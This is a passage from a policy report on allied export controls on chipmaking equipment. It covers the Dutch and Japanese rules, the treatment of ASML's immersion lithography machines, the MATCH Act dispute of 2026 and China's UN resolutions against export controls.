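A planar transistor lies flat in the silicon, while newer types rise out of it so that the gate can control the current from several sides. Half-pitch is half the distance between one line of a repeating pattern and the next.

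CSIS explains in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* how these thresholds worked for equipment. The rule required a licence for any sale to China of eleven listed types of machine, which only makers of advanced chips use. Most other machines can make both old and new chips, and whether those needed a licence depended on the factory. For example, the 14-nanometre plants of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, could expect to be refused every kind of machine, while its 28-nanometre plants could freely buy the general machines but not the eleven listed types.

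A Chinese company could therefore keep expanding if it gave up on advanced chips. Officials would by default refuse sales to Chinese-owned plants, but they judged sales to plants owned by companies from trusted countries case by case. Soon afterwards they gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep equipping their plants in China. The rules also covered components and expert advice, because a buyer might otherwise have ordered a machine's parts and hired someone to assemble them.

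### Why the rules depended on Dutch and Japanese firms

No company outside the United States sold a substitute for the eleven listed machines in 2022, and nearly every Chinese chip factory relied on American equipment. CSIS concluded that the United States could hold China back by itself for a short time. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

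The danger was backfilling, though it would have been slower than in the furnace example because Dutch and Japanese firms had no equivalent machines ready to sell. They had the skills to develop them, but spending billions to compete with an established American supplier had made little sense. The October rules removed that supplier from China, a large and growing market. Without American competition there, a Japanese firm might have found the investment worthwhile, and could later have used the new machines to compete with American firms elsewhere.

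American companies, however, did not make the leading lithography machines. Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, China had consistently bought over 60 percent of its imported chipmaking equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

American law did not yet fill this gap. The October rules used a foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, notes that the rule applied to chips but not to the machines that make them.

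The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises American companies' comments on the October rules. Many objected that the government should have secured other countries' support first, and some warned that customers would "design out" American parts to escape American law. The bureau answered that it was acting "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption", but such adoption was unlikely because Russia could veto it in Wassenaar.

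CSIS gives two reasons why Washington moved first anyway. Chinese companies were buying machines as fast as they could, so each month of negotiation would have left them better supplied. American officials also wanted to show allies that the United States would bear any burden it asked them to bear.

### The talks of January 2023

On 27 January 2023, after meetings in Washington, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed to restrict some of their countries' exports of chipmaking equipment. None of the three governments (US, Dutch and Japanese) published a text. Swanson learned of the agreement from people familiar with it, and the White House and the Dutch government declined to comment.

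Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because they still had details to settle. The vagueness was also useful because China has often used trade to punish governments that displease it, and both Japan and the Netherlands had companies doing business there. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) cites a person familiar with the talks who attributed the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation. For similar reasons, each government would write its own rules instead of copying the American ones.

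CSIS inferred from the structure of the industry that the United States wanted the Netherlands and Japan to prevent their firms from backfilling and to stop exporting their own advanced lithography machines to China. People with knowledge of the deal confirmed to CSIS that it covered both.

A country that promises not to backfill gives up sales its firms have not yet made, whereas restricting lithography meant giving up existing business in which the Dutch firm ASML had no American competitor. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese, like the Americans, feared that foreign competitors would replace them in China.

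The understanding has much less structure than any of the four supplier groups. It has no public control list, guidelines or rule for admitting new members, and the three governments have not said that they notify each other of refused sales. No member has a veto, but the members have not published any commitments either. Outsiders could learn the terms only once the national rules came out.

### Three sets of national rules

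The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced export controls on chipmaking equipment in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. In the letter, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she said she would have preferred a Wassenaar listing and would propose one, but that Russia could block it, so the Netherlands would also make a national list. The BBC's *US-China chip war* noted that she announced the measures without naming China or ASML.

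The regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, in June. It covers six kinds of equipment: certain immersion lithography machines, three kinds of machine that lay down thin films, the protective films used over EUV masks, and the equipment for making those films. It also covers related software and know-how. The ministry expected only 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year afterwards.

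Japan's list was longer. The government amended an existing ordinance, raising the number of controlled categories of chipmaking equipment from 10 to 33 (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* sorts the 23 new categories by manufacturing step. Eleven are for depositing films, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection.

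| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022, revised November 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Equipment | Eleven listed types, plus other machines for advanced plants | Six kinds | 23 new items |
| China named | Yes | No | No |
| Licence policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced plants | Case by case | Stricter procedure for China than for trusted countries |
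| Stated ground | National security and foreign policy, including human rights | Public security | Preventing military use |

The Dutch government based its rules on Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state make its own list of controlled goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Before the rules appeared, CSIS had expected the government to use Article 4, which allows controls on unlisted goods that may serve weapons of mass destruction. Under Article 9, officials did not have to connect each machine to a nuclear or missile programme. Mayer Brown (2023) translates the government's stated reason as a risk to "public security interests, including international peace and stability".

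Both allies said that their controls did not target a particular country. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the measure "country-neutral". NTD's *Japan Tightens Chipmaking Equipment Exports Amid US-China Tech Spat* quotes the Japanese minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura: "we don't have one specific country in mind". That is true of the legal texts. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that the Japanese licence requirement applies to every destination.

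The procedures are less neutral. Japan has a simplified procedure for exports to 42 countries and territories, including the United States and Taiwan. A Japanese firm with a good compliance record can get one general licence for many shipments to those places. To export to China, the firm needs either a licence for each export or a special licence limited to a customer it already deals with. The Dutch regulation makes no such distinction, but officials consider the destination when they decide each case. CSIS observed that the Dutch might never publish a change from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial.

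Neutral wording still has some value for a buyer. A Chinese company that wants a Dutch machine can apply through ASML and may get it, and the Dutch government can apply the rules less strictly without amending the law. But outsiders cannot check whether officials judge a Chinese order by the same standard as an Indian one.

Schreinemacher's letter also weakens the claim that the policy concerns only security. It lists three aims for officials to weigh in each case: preventing military use, avoiding unwanted strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The first would be familiar in any supplier group, but the third is hard to distinguish from holding back a competitor. China could cite the letter to make that argument.

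### One immersion machine, 2019 to 2026

ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:1980i is an immersion machine that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A film of water between its lens and the silicon wafer allows the lens to collect light from wider angles. The numerical aperture, a measure of that angle, is 1.35 for this machine. The rules control a machine if the smallest pattern it can print is estimated at 45 nanometres or less. The estimate is the wavelength of the light multiplied by a constant, K, and divided by the numerical aperture.

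An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With K set at 0.35, as on the Wassenaar list, its calculated resolution is 50 nanometres, which falls outside the control. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 extended the control to immersion lithography by changing one constant, setting K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres. An older dry machine, which doesn't use water, has an aperture of about 0.93. Even with the lower K, its calculated resolution is 52 nanometres, still outside the control.

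The Dutch rule of 2023 had a second condition that Japan's draft did not. Immersion machines print the finest chips in several exposures, and each pattern has to line up with the one beneath it. The Dutch rule covered only machines with an alignment error, or overlay, of 1.50 nanometres or less. ASML said this meant its NXT:2000i and later immersion models, in a statement reprinted in Overclock3D's *ASML responds to new Dutch Semiconductor Export Restrictions*. The 1980i is slightly less precise, so it needed no Dutch licence.

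The United States then controlled the 1980i directly. American export law normally applies to a foreign-made product bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. The October 2023 rule lowered that threshold to zero for lithography machines just outside the Dutch limit, so the law covered a 1980i with even a single American component if the machine was going to an advanced chip plant. The rule exempted machines from a country that had put them on its own control list.

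According to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), the Dutch government extended its licence requirement in September 2024 to machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, and expected nine applications at first and five a year after that. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* identifies the models as the 1970i and 1980i. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* calls the result the "same rules, a different regulator". Chinese customers gained little from the change, but the Netherlands regained the power to decide on a Dutch company's exports.

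| From | Dutch treatment of the 1980i | American treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No licence needed, though the government stops licensing EUV machines for China | No licence needed for the machine |
| October 2022 | No change | American parts and personnel need a licence to support advanced Chinese plants |
| September 2023 | No licence needed, because its overlay is above 1.50 nanometres | No change |
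| November 2023 | No change | Licence needed for advanced plants if the machine has any American content |
| September 2024 | Licence needed for any destination outside the EU | The zero-content rule gives way to the Dutch licence |
| April 2025 | Licence also needed for upgrades that raise its output | Other American rules continue to apply |
| November 2025 | Stays on the Dutch list when the EU lists more precise machines | No change to the Dutch licence |

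The April 2025 changes addressed the possibility that a Chinese plant unable to buy another scanner under the earlier rules would instead buy equipment to speed up the ones it had. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) requires a licence for anything designed to raise a controlled scanner's hourly output by 1 percent or more. It also adds controls on several film-depositing machines, tools that find defects or measure alignment, and software that adjusts a pattern in advance to offset printing distortions.

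In November 2025, the controls on the most precise immersion machines moved from Dutch law to the European Union's common list, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). This was part of the EU update that went beyond Wassenaar. The Netherlands had been the only EU state visibly responsible for those controls and now shares the responsibility with 26 others, but it still has to defend by itself the control on the 1980i.

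Servicing remains the least settled part of the understandings. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software and visits from engineers for as long as it runs. The Dutch rules cover specially designed parts and the know-how needed to use a controlled machine, but officials can license them. Techzine reports that under Prime Minister Mark Rutte the Dutch gave ASML more freedom to maintain and repair machines in China than Washington wanted. In 2022 the American rules restricted American citizens who helped advanced Chinese plants, whatever company they worked for, but the 2023 revision eased this for those employed by firms from close allies.

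Servicing is important despite the small number of licence applications. If ASML stopped maintaining the machines China already has, their output would gradually fall, unless Chinese engineers learned to do the work. Ending servicing would be harsher than refusing new sales, because it would affect machines that the Dutch government allowed ASML to sell.

### The American exemption for allies

In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule from chips to some chipmaking machines. It claimed jurisdiction over listed machines going to China, wherever they were made, if they were produced with American technology or contained a chip that was. Nearly all modern machines contain such a chip. But the rule exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls.

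South Korea and Taiwan were not on the list. A South Korean toolmaker could therefore need an American licence for a sale to China when a Japanese competitor needed only a Japanese one. This exemption gave governments a stronger reason to adopt matching controls than the licence exception of September 2024, which had made it easier to buy from the United States, because it kept the United States out of decisions about their own exports.

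The Dutch published the next expansion of their controls six weeks later, although they attributed it to new technical knowledge and did not mention the American rule. The exemption shows how the 2023 understanding differs from a group with a consensus rule, because Washington wrote the list of exempt countries itself and can remove one by amending its own regulation. An ally that relaxed its controls would risk having the American rule apply instead.

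### Purchases, sales and Chinese chips

Chinese chipmakers had more than seven months to prepare between the January talks and the start of the Dutch controls. China accounted for 8 percent of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023 and 46 percent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Some of these machines filled older orders that ASML had been slow to deliver, and many were for making ordinary chips, but the delay helped any buyer who expected the rules to tighten.

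Sales to China continued after the rules took effect. HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026), an article on a Hungarian technology site, puts China's share of ASML's machine revenue at 49 percent in the first half of 2024, 41 percent for the whole of 2024 and 33 percent for 2025. It reports that Chinese companies spent about 13 billion dollars on DUV machines in 2024 and 2025, and cites estimates that they have stockpiled more than 300. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, also made about half its sales in China in the spring of 2024.

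In March 2023, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it expected no material effect from the Dutch measures. This forecast was correct, and even cautious, for the next two years. China's share of ASML's sales fell later. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026.

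China's share of ASML's sales may be falling for reasons other than the controls. Chinese plants may be using up their stockpiles, and the AI boom has raised ASML's sales in other countries. But growth elsewhere probably does not explain the whole change. If Chinese purchases had stayed level, ASML's total sales would have had to rise by roughly 65 percent in one year for the share to fall from 33 to 20 percent.

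The chips China can make are a better test of the understandings than the equipment it buys. SMIC was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2022. In August 2023, days before the Dutch rule took effect, Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made at the 7-nanometre generation. Evertiq describes the 1970i and 1980i as designed for chips of that class. The first Dutch rule had therefore left out machines good enough for the chips that the three governments most wanted to keep China from making. The American rule of late 2023 and the Dutch rule of 2024 covered those machines.

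China's own lithography was much further behind. In early 2023, CSIS judged that machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese maker, were more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese ones in the chips they could produce. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the required light but had not yet produced working chips. If the report is correct, China had begun to solve the industry's hardest problem sooner than most outsiders expected, though a prototype is still far from a machine that can run continuously in a factory.

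In June 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the American Secretary of Commerce, had raised with ASML's executives an American suspicion that one of the company's EUV machines was operating in China. ASML denied it. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that people in the industry ridiculed the rumour. Liu thought that without EUV, and with less access to DUV machines, Chinese chipmakers could make only limited progress with older equipment and new methods.

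Supporters of the controls can cite that ceiling. Chinese companies can make advanced chips on immersion machines, but they need more exposures for each layer, which takes longer and creates more chances for an error to ruin a chip. On this reading, the controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China without preventing their production, and the stockpile suggests that the governments should have acted faster and set a lower threshold in 2023.

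ASML draws a different conclusion from the same record. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, said in October 2026 that further American restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Christophe Fouquet, its chief executive, accepts limits on the most advanced technology but argues, according to HardverFokusz.hu, that supplying other machines under control lets the supplier see where Chinese chipmaking is heading and influence it. ASML profits from those sales, so it has a financial interest in the question. But CSIS, which praised the 2023 deal, made a similar assumption about incentives when it warned that a closed market attracts new suppliers.

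Both readings can be true, over different periods. Controls can reduce China's output for several years and also persuade its government and chipmakers to pay for domestic versions of tools they would otherwise have bought abroad. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, so not all of that investment is a response to the controls. As of late 2026, the evidence that the controls have slowed production of advanced chips is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how long the delay will last. The Dutch and Japanese measures do not appear to have worked quickly, since their first effect was a rush to buy equipment.

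### China's protest and the allies' costs

China protested the controls even though they did not name it. In May 2023 its Ministry of Commerce called Japan's measures an abuse of export controls and a departure from international trade rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). The ministry urged Japan to withdraw them at once and said they harmed both countries' chip industries. Mayer Brown noted a possible connection between the Dutch regulation and the controls China announced on two minerals used in chips a few days after the regulation was published. When the Dutch expanded their rules in 2024, China said it was dissatisfied.

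Keeping the January understanding secret may still have helped, because it gave the Dutch and Japanese governments several months to draft their rules without a public text for China to attack. Neither government withdrew under pressure. But the secrecy did nothing to persuade China that the rules were fair. China learned of the restrictions from newspaper leaks and then read that they were not aimed at any particular country, so it had little reason to believe the stated purpose.

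The argument within the coalition is about money. ASML, the largest Dutch company, made good profits selling lithography machines to China and had no American rival. The restrictions that the United States asked the Netherlands to impose benefited the security of all the allies, but ASML and its suppliers bore most of the lost sales. The Netherlands and Japan also had to expect retaliation for a policy that the United States had started.

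In written answers from May 2026, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned that broad restrictions could significantly reduce chip equipment companies' revenue and weaken their market position (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, 2026). He repeated that Dutch policy is country-neutral and that "export control is not an export ban". In further answers that June, he said that consulting within the multilateral groups helps give companies a level playing field, but that national security comes first (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

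American companies also complain of unfairness. They lost the Chinese market for eleven types of machine in October 2022, before any ally had given up any further sales. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that no ally had put comparable restrictions on its own citizens' work for advanced Chinese chip plants. CSIS also thought the allies' losses might be temporary, because the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all preparing to subsidise new chip factories, which would buy the machines that China could not. Much of that demand has since come from the AI boom rather than the subsidies.

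The Dutch are more exposed economically, since ASML matters far more to their economy than any one toolmaker does to the American one, but the American companies have the stronger case about the rules. For most of the period since 2022 they have faced wider restrictions than ASML, particularly on servicing, and each time the Dutch licensed something the United States would have refused, an American competitor could complain that an ally was undercutting it. A group with a no-undercut rule would at least have required the two governments to talk first. The 2023 understanding has no such published rule, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed to compel the allies to match American terms.

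## The MATCH Act and the dispute among the equipment suppliers

Two Republican and two Democratic senators, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026, and House members introduced their own version the same month. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies that make chipmaking equipment a deadline to stop selling and servicing certain machines in China. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply American law to that ally's exports.

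Under the MATCH Act, the United States would not need its partners' consent, whereas it did in 2008, when it pushed reluctant members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India.

### What the Senate bill requires

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would first require the Commerce and State Departments to review and list the equipment and factories it covers, within 60 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards.

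A machine qualifies for control if China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make enough good substitutes to meet 75 percent of their demand. A substitute is good if makers of advanced chips outside those countries would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's product. The test is sensible because controlling machines that Chinese firms already make well would cost allied firms sales and deny China little. But some equipment, including all immersion lithography machines, is covered from the start.

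The factories include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and every plant belonging to certain companies, such as SMIC and Huawei, whatever it makes. SMIC would therefore no longer be free to buy general-purpose machines for its 28-nanometre plants.

Starting on the day the bill becomes law, American diplomats must ask each allied supplier to refuse all exports of the listed equipment to China, except to plants there that foreign companies already own. They must also ask it to stop supplying or servicing the listed factories. After 90 days, officials brief Congress on their progress and on incentives they could offer.

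By day 150, the Commerce Department must impose the same restrictions on American companies. For each ally, the two departments must also certify either that it has adopted equivalent controls, or that it has not, diplomacy has been exhausted, and further delay would materially undermine American security. In the second case, the Commerce Department must extend American jurisdiction to the ally's equipment, refuse licences for servicing and prohibit sales to the listed factories.

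The departments can postpone the certification once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls and the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agree. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, an ally would have until 31 May, or until 29 August with the postponement.

If an ally aligns its controls later, the Commerce Department "may" lift the American controls, but it must reimpose them within 60 days if officials find that the ally has materially weakened its own. An ally that aligned late would therefore have no right to regain its authority, and would risk losing it again if it weakened its controls.

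The same bill describes a diplomatic agreement, supported by positive incentives, as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". That is a nonbinding opinion of Congress. The bill requires officials to assess incentives but does not provide any.

### How the bill reaches foreign machines

The Senate bill covers any foreign product with "more than zero percent" American content, whereas the usual threshold is a quarter of the product's value. It would cover a 60-million-dollar Dutch machine that contained a single American valve worth 200 dollars, or about 0.0003 percent of the machine's price.

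The manufacturer could not avoid the bill's controls by switching to a German valve, because the bill also covers machines containing chips presumed to be made with American technology, much as the foreign direct product rule of December 2024 does. That rule exempts the Netherlands and Japan, whereas the bill would exempt an ally only if it matched American policy.

The Commerce Department could also act indirectly by restricting the use of essential components. ASML's immersion machines need a laser, which often comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns. The department could forbid the use of Cymer's lasers in machines for China, which would be easier to enforce than a claim of jurisdiction over the whole machine.

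### The House version and the defence bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner offered to the Foreign Affairs Committee that April, gives allies more time than the Senate version but makes the threat more automatic. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls the two versions identical in substance, which the texts do not support.

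| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single waiver | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Required licence policy | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| American content that counts | Any | Any that is itself controlled |
| What triggers American jurisdiction | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed | Officials do not certify that all allies have aligned |
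| Expiry | None | After five years |
| Diplomatic agreement called the best path | Yes | No |

The most important difference between the bills is what triggers the controls. Under the Senate bill, officials who did not want to punish an ally could miss the legal deadline for certification, and no controls on the ally would follow until they signed. Under the House text, inaction would trigger the controls. The House text also requires the Commerce Department to write to the heads of allied equipment companies about the penalties for breaking the new rules. But a presumption of denial leaves room for exceptions, and the five-year limit would force Congress to reconsider.

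Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The plan in July was to include it, along with two bills on AI chips, in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the combined text. Press accounts give the allies' deadline as 150 days, which suggests that the negotiators were working from the Senate version, but the trigger and the expiry date remained unknown.

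### The case for forcing alignment

CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a commentary by two researchers at a Washington think tank, presents the allies' hesitation as a coordination problem. Restrictions work only if all the supplier countries impose them together, and "no country wants to be the first" to give up the Chinese market. A common deadline would solve this by making them all leave at once.

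The commentary also argues that machines matter more than chips, because smuggled AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a machine keeps producing new ones. CNAS also responds to the warning that controls push China to build its own tools. It argues that the present arrangement already helps China do so, because Chinese engineers learn from the foreign companies that sell and service equipment there.

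The American companies' clearest complaint is also about servicing. ChinaTalk reports that the main American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without servicing.

ChinaTalk is less certain. Many of the engineers who maintain the machines are locally hired Chinese who could keep working for the chipmakers if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. Spare parts would be harder to replace, though RSLaser, a Beijing company, might be able to supply lasers. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese firms are at or near the required standard in etching and film deposition but not in lithography. The bill would therefore probably hurt Chinese chipmaking most through the loss of ASML, and the Netherlands would bear much of the cost.

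### What the allies object to

The Dutch government objects to the bill's reach, saying that the Netherlands must decide on its own exports and that existing agreements are enough to deal with American concerns. Dutch ministers raised this in Washington twice in a short period, most recently in June, when trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma came away mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Dutch and European officials also argue that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines.

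The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to 9 billion dollars in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). An article by the Taiwanese journalist 葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026), cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, warned of a disproportionate burden on European firms and disruption to chip supply chains.

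The Japanese government does not appear to have protested in public, although Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure as ASML. It may prefer to negotiate privately, or expect the Dutch to do the arguing, so its silence is not evidence that it agrees.

### November and December 2026

In September the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, was still confident of a compromise with President Trump, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). By mid-November his government had taken a harder line, telling POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 18 November 2026).

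A week later the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated the objection to American export policy during a visit to Beijing (People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026)). The Netherlands is an American ally, and the policy was meant to restrain China.

On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament how the government planned to respond to the bill. The Netherlands would first work with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If it passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters for these details. On 27 November Jetten said he would raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

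EU trade ministers discussed the dispute on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, and several ministers raised it with the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He said that European controls worked and had no leakage, and offered closer coordination with the United States "on an equal footing".

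In Paris on 2 December, Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". President Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, without mentioning the United States (Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026)).

The bill nevertheless moved forward. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three chip bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that the text could come out within days. Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress (*Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, The Hague Insider, 2026).

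As of 5 December, Congress had not voted on the bill. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) expected a vote in the middle of the month and saw almost no chance that the bill would fail while it was tied to the defence budget. According to 葉, a senior European official said that the White House, when asked, had called the bill purely an initiative of Congress.

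### Whether a threat can hold the suppliers together

The furnace example from the start separates two situations. In the first, a sale is worth 10 and a government values denial at 12, so it needs only assurance that the other suppliers will refuse too. A law that binds them all on the same day gives it that assurance. CNAS describes this situation, in which a government might be privately relieved by a law it publicly protests.

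If the allied government values denial at only 8, it would rather sell, and assurance does not help, so it has to face a penalty for selling. While the United States refuses the buyer, the ally gets 10 from selling and 8 from refusing, so a penalty above 2 is enough. If the United States is selling too, the ally gets 5 from selling and nothing from refusing, so the penalty has to exceed 5. A smaller penalty is therefore enough when the government threatening it has given up its own sales.

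CNAS also raises a concern about fairness, because Washington is asking allied companies to give up Chinese revenue while American companies may still sell China some AI chips. It wants the United States to tighten those chip controls as well. Another bill in the defence package would partly do this by barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia can already sell its older H200 chips to China with case-by-case approval.

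Dutch statements and actions fit the second situation better. The Dutch have complained publicly about losing authority and revenue, not about the risk that Nikon would take ASML's orders. Some of this may be aimed at Beijing, since a government that Washington has forced to act can hope for milder Chinese retaliation. But a government looking only for an excuse would have little need to organise five other EU states, lobby Congress and discuss countermeasures.

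Past threats give mixed evidence. In 2023 the United States adopted a rule covering machines with any American content. The Netherlands imposed its own controls on the same machines in 2024, which returned the licensing decision to The Hague. This suggests that pressure can bring an ally into line, but Dutch officials remained free to approve a sale. The MATCH Act would require them to refuse, or at least to presume refusal, so the Netherlands would regain responsibility for licensing but have little discretion.

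ChinaTalk describes a less successful attempt from 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume work, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk considers the present case different because the allies have been negotiating over chip tools for years and only particular companies stand to lose, whereas European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply. The second difference is less convincing for the Netherlands, because ASML is Europe's most valuable company and the Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called the bill disastrous for both ASML and the Dutch economy.

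The threat is strong because ASML cannot easily do without American parts, but its credibility also depends on the administration's willingness to carry it out. According to ChinaTalk, the government has made no substantial update to its chip controls since December 2024 and would probably enforce the new law as lightly as it could. If officials are reluctant to act, the threat could cause resentment of the United States without stopping the sales.

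Even firm enforcement would not give a supplier group everything it needs. American law can make ASML refuse an order for a new machine, which is large and easy to trace. But to stop locally hired engineers from repairing machines, or lasers from reaching Chinese plants through third companies, Dutch and Japanese officials would have to watch their own firms and share what they find. A government has little reason to help with this while it is asking Washington not to enforce the law.

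Passing the bill as drafted would most likely reduce allied sales of new machines and worsen cooperation on everything else. The threat could still help if it led to a settlement before the deadline, and both texts allow for one by accepting allied policies with "the same practical effect" as the American rules. The Netherlands could tighten its controls on immersion machines and servicing under its own law, and the United States could certify those controls. For the Dutch to see this as an agreement, Washington would probably have to offer something in return and tolerate an occasional Dutch licence that it would have refused.

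## The objections of excluded states at the United Nations and China's own export controls

Unlike the governments arguing over the MATCH Act, most governments have no stake in making chips or chipmaking equipment, and they have no say when suppliers set the terms. They do have an equal vote in the United Nations General Assembly, which has 193 members. Since 2021 China has campaigned there against what it calls the abuse of export controls, while building up its own, some of which reach further than the ones it criticises.

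### What the resolutions ask for

The campaign's first success was the UN General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). Huang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, described it as the first arms control resolution Beijing had proposed in 30 years. It is a recommendation, so no state has to follow it.

The resolution urges states to promote cooperation on technology for peaceful purposes and "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken". Those words closely follow Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they protect trade in chemicals between the treaty's parties. The resolution applies them to all materials, equipment and technology, and to every state. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on undue restrictions. The United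 Nations published the replies, including those from the United States, Britain and the European Union, in a 78-page report in 2022.

The text refers to "non-proliferation control arrangements" without naming any supplier group. These arrangements should be open to every state and should not restrict what developing countries need for peaceful purposes. Members of supplier groups could hardly accept the first demand, because it would end their power to decide whom to admit. A licensing officer could not apply the second without already knowing whether a purchase is peaceful, which is what the licence review is supposed to find out.

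The UN General Assembly passed a second version under the same title in December 2022. It kept both demands. The first version had recognised an "inalienable right" to the fullest possible exchange of technology "in accordance with relevant international obligations", and the second dropped that qualification from the paragraph. The third version, which the Assembly passed in December 2024, changed more.

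| | 2021 and 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join supplier groups | All states | Groups should be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |
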